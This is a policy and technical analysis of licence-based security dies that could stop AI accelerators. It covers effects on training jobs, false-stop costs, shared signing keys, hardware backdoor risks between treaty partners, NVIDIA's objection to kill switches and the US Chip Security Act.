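A training job keeps its data in three places. The compute die's flip-flops and caches hold the numbers it is working on. HBM holds the model's weights and the optimiser state, the extra numbers that the training method keeps for each weight. The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume, to storage outside the accelerator. A security die can't reach the checkpoint, so if it stops the chip, the job should lose at most the work done since the last save, plus the time to restart.

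HBM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes every cell, typically within 32 milliseconds. If refreshing stops, the contents are lost gradually because many cells hold their charge for much longer, but the job can no longer rely on them. Memory chips can refresh themselves while they have power, but the controller has to switch them into that mode first, and a sudden power cut leaves it no time to do so.

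No published test seems to have compared these stops on an AI accelerator. The table infers their effects from how the parts work.

| Control | Data in the compute die | Data in HBM | Can the job continue from the same point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the compute die's power | Lost | Soon unreliable, unless the memory was already refreshing itself | No |
| Stop only the core clock | Kept | Kept, if the memory controller has its own clock | Possibly, after a short stop |
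| Reset the compute die | Lost | Usually lost, because start-up firmware often clears it | No |
| Refuse to boot | Already lost | Already lost | No |
| Lock the HBM base dies | Kept, but the job soon crashes | Kept, if the base dies take over refreshing | Only with software designed for it |
| Cut or reset the memory | Kept, but of little use | Lost | No |

Stopping the core clock does the least damage to the chip's data, but the rest of the system keeps running. The host computer may reset an accelerator that doesn't respond for several seconds. The other accelerators in the job wait for its results, and their software typically times out after several minutes. A job might survive a stop of a second or two, but probably not one long enough for the owner to apply for a new licence.

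If the base die returns meaningless data while the memory is locked, the compute die might keep calculating with it and save the bad results in the next checkpoint. The base die should instead return data that always fails the memory's error check, so that the job crashes cleanly.

A service that answers users' questions loses less when a chip stops. Its weights don't change, so another copy is always in storage, and a second server can rebuild the working data for a conversation from the conversation's text. Users may notice only a delay if one accelerator stops, but the service goes down if they all do.

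### How long recovery takes

To recover a training run, the operator has to notice the fault, restart the accelerator or swap in a spare, load the checkpoint and repeat the lost work. If the security die prevents the accelerator from booting, a spare is the only quick option.

Loading the checkpoint can be surprisingly fast. Training commonly needs about 14 bytes per weight: 2 for a working copy, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the optimiser state. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, that comes to

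405 × 10⁹ × 14 bytes ≈ 5.7 TB

A storage system that delivers 1 terabyte a second could load this in about 6 seconds. Finding the fault, restarting the software on thousands of machines and repeating the lost work take much longer.

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, on 16,384 accelerators, gives a rough limit for the total. With 47 planned interruptions on top of the 419 unexpected ones, it had about 8.6 a day. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Even if interruptions caused all the lost time, the average cost of each was at most

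0.1 × 1,440 minutes ÷ 8.6 ≈ 17 minutes

### An orderly stop

A licence expires at a known time, so the security die can give plenty of warning. An orderly stop could go like this:

1. A day before the licence expires, the security die alerts the operator through the server's management system.
2. If no renewal arrives, the operator's software stops giving the accelerator new jobs.
3. Ten minutes before the deadline, the running job saves a checkpoint.
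4. The accelerator slows its clock in stages.
5. The compute die stops its clocks, after switching the HBM to self-refresh if the operator expects to resume soon.
6. At the deadline the security die cuts the power, turning off the rails in a safe order.

If the security die throttles memory or links, the job has to save its checkpoint before the slowdown begins, because saving uses both. Slowing down in stages also protects the electricity supply. At 1,200 watts each, 16,384 accelerators draw about 20 megawatts, and if they all stopped at once, the site's power equipment would have to handle the sudden drop in load.

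The security die must not wait for the compute die to report that it has finished, or an owner could prevent the shutdown by never sending the report. The first five steps can therefore use ordinary software that nobody has to trust, since an owner who ignores the warnings risks only their own work.

A warning probably wouldn't help someone who is breaking the rules much, because large training runs save checkpoints regularly anyway and an abrupt stop would set them back perhaps a few minutes. A bigger limitation is that chips keep running until their licences expire, so a regulator that suddenly learns that a particular kind of AI system is dangerous can't use licences to stop it immediately.

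### The cost of false stops

Suppose that each security die wrongly stops its accelerator once in ten years. In a cluster the size of Meta's, that means

16,384 ÷ (10 × 365 days) ≈ 4.5 false stops a day

on top of the 8.6 interruptions a day that Meta already had. At 17 minutes each, they would take up about an hour and a quarter a day, or 5 per cent of the run's time. The once-in-ten-years rate is only an assumption, since nobody has built such a die, and newer clusters may recover faster than Meta's did in 2024.

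Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare. They roughly guess that a cost increase would be a significant burden for AI developers at 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require the hardware, and 20 per cent if there is high-level support for it. The 5 per cent loss from false stops would by itself reach the threshold for hardware required by regulations. To keep the loss to 1 per cent, each die could cause a false stop only about once in 53 years, or about once in 320 years with 100,000 accelerators working on one job.

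More security parts make accidental shutdowns harder to avoid. If each of twelve memory stacks has its own lock, and any lock that fails shut stops the accelerator, then each lock has to be twelve times as reliable as a single security die to keep the same overall rate of shutdowns.

Operators can reduce the damage by saving more often. A common rule of thumb, which John Young published in 1974, puts the best interval between checkpoints at

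√(2 × s × M)

where s is the time it takes to save and M is the average time between interruptions. If saving pauses the job for 30 seconds, the best interval is about 13 minutes with 8.6 interruptions a day and 10.5 minutes with 13.1. But saving more often also takes time away from training.

A false alarm could also ruin an accelerator if it triggered the tamper response that Petrie and Aarne propose. If one in a hundred false stops triggered that response, a cluster of 16,384 accelerators would lose about 16 a year.

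Spares can replace individual accelerators, but they don't help if the whole cluster loses contact with the authoriser. Suppose that licences last a week, expire at times spread evenly over the week, and renew only at the last moment. Then a licence runs out every

604,800 seconds ÷ 16,384 ≈ 37 seconds

so a network failure would stop the first accelerator, and with it the training run, in under a minute. If every chip renewed daily instead, each would have at least six days left when the connection failed. Each renewal should reset the remaining time to seven days rather than add seven more, or owners could stockpile time.

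Long licences don't protect against a power failure, though, because the usage allowance in Petrie's off-switch design resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. A storm that cut off a data centre's power and communications would leave every chip waiting for a new licence when the power came back. Petrie suggests planning for satellite links as a backup.

### Who could misuse the control?

Someone who steals a copy of the authoriser's signing key can issue licences that keep chips running, but can't use it to stop them, because a chip that stops when its licence runs out needs no "off" command. To stop chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key, block new licences from arriving, or find a flaw in the security die. Destroying the key or blocking licences would stop chips only as their existing licences ran out, so the victims would have some time to respond.

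A manufacturer could do more harm by hiding a stop command in the compute die or the security die, or by signing a firmware update that will not start. Neither method would require the licence key or any delay.

A treaty partner that helps to issue licences could refuse to renew them, or it could tamper with the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider letting each of two rival blocs build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that the other couldn't defeat. They think this could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because one bloc could plant flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips.

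They suggest that each bloc supply one processor, with the device locking down if the two disagree. They argue that each processor would then block the use of backdoors in the other. That is true of a backdoor that approves forbidden work, but not of one that stops the chip, because a processor that wrongly refuses permission will cause a disagreement and lock the device. The arrangement also doubles the rate of false stops. If each processor fails once in ten years, one of the pair will fail about every five years. Petrie and Aarne suggest a majority vote among three processors, which would avoid both problems as long as no two of them failed or colluded at the same time.

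Aarne and Petrie's other remedy is to design the hardware jointly and have the designers justify each choice. They point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Such a weakness is hard to find in a finished design, but joint design makes it harder to insert because a rival's engineers can ask the reason for every detail.

### Sharing the authority to stop chips

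Petrie proposes that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the signing keys. This prevents one thief or one corrupt official from issuing licences, but it also makes it easier to stop chips. If k of n parties have to sign each licence, then n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. Losing that many keys has the same effect. With five parties, the choices include:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs to issue licences | Refusals or lost keys that stop the chips |
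|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If two rivals share control and either can sign alone, each can license its own chips, so the control has no effect. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's data centres by withholding its signature. Adding a third party and requiring any two signatures solves both problems only if both rivals trust the third party, and the difficulty of finding one was a reason for building the security die.

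The parties could make a refusal to renew a licence less damaging. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that chips enforce rather than simple licences, and their options include extending existing rules when the parties disagree and falling back on a baseline set of rules. A similar fallback for licences might let a chip keep running at reduced speed after its licence expires or, with a more complicated security die, run only approved civilian services.

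The parties also have to protect the voting rules. Under Petrie and Aarne's proposal, a guarantee processor would accept a change to its rules only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approved it. A change could also alter how the processor accepts later changes, so without a limit, a majority could vote to remove a minority's say. A die with a fixed voting rule avoids this problem, but the parties couldn't adjust the rule if a new country joined.

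Petrie would also use different signing keys for different batches of chips. If a million accelerators were divided into 20 equal batches, someone who stole one key could authorise 50,000 of them, and losing one key would leave the same number with no way to be authorised. The authoriser should store the keys separately, or one break-in could expose them all.

### NVIDIA's objection

In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator accused NVIDIA of building kill switches and tracking features into its accelerators, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. NVIDIA denied this in August and argued that no government should require such features. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a hardware kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control, and an open invitation for disaster". NVIDIA argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure for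 hackers to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. It notes that its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It prefers software that customers choose to use and control themselves.

NVIDIA's main precedent is the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. In the best-known attack, Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could get around the government's access by guessing a 16-bit check value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. A security die could use much stronger checks, but Clipper is a fair warning against relying on a mechanism that outsiders haven't examined. Clipper's encryption algorithm was secret, whereas the security die's supporters want to publish the die's design.

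Publishing the design answers the complaint about secret backdoors. The objection about a single point of failure is stronger. Petrie's thousands of checking circuits remove that point from the chip, and shared keys make it less likely that one thief or one official could misuse the system, but every chip still depends on someone issuing licences. The medical and radar examples are weaker objections, because an agreement could be limited to the most powerful data-centre accelerators. Aarne and Petrie expect it could probably exempt consumer GPUs.

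NVIDIA is right that the user could not control the switch. A treaty would include a switch for that very reason, so no technical improvement will satisfy someone who objects to the principle. The choice is between the risk that someone will misuse the switch and the risk that, without one, a state will secretly break the agreement.

NVIDIA has since moved partly away from purely optional software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI hardware) outside the United States to use the tool to help combat smuggling. Fleet Intelligence is for tracking chips, not stopping them.

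### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is about finding smuggled chips and doesn't require a security die or any other means of stopping a chip. As of early December 2026, it was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese government objected to the plan in July.

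The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 counts periodic inspections of data centres as a mechanism (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Companies could also vouch for where their chips are, or the chips could answer a timed signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that a chip is nearby. In optical fibre, an extra 80 kilometres adds about 0.8 milliseconds to the round trip. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay.

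The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics, argues that this kind of location check needs only a software update and can't turn a chip off. The fund, which campaigns for the bill, says it also opposes kill switches. It quotes a clause from an earlier version of the bill that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. Some policy experts still worry that location checks could lead to more intrusive controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

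The industry has also questioned whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this.

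Under the March text, Commerce would have a year to introduce the basic requirement, along with a rule that companies report chips whose location they can't confirm. It would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require any it considered appropriate. If the Act became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.
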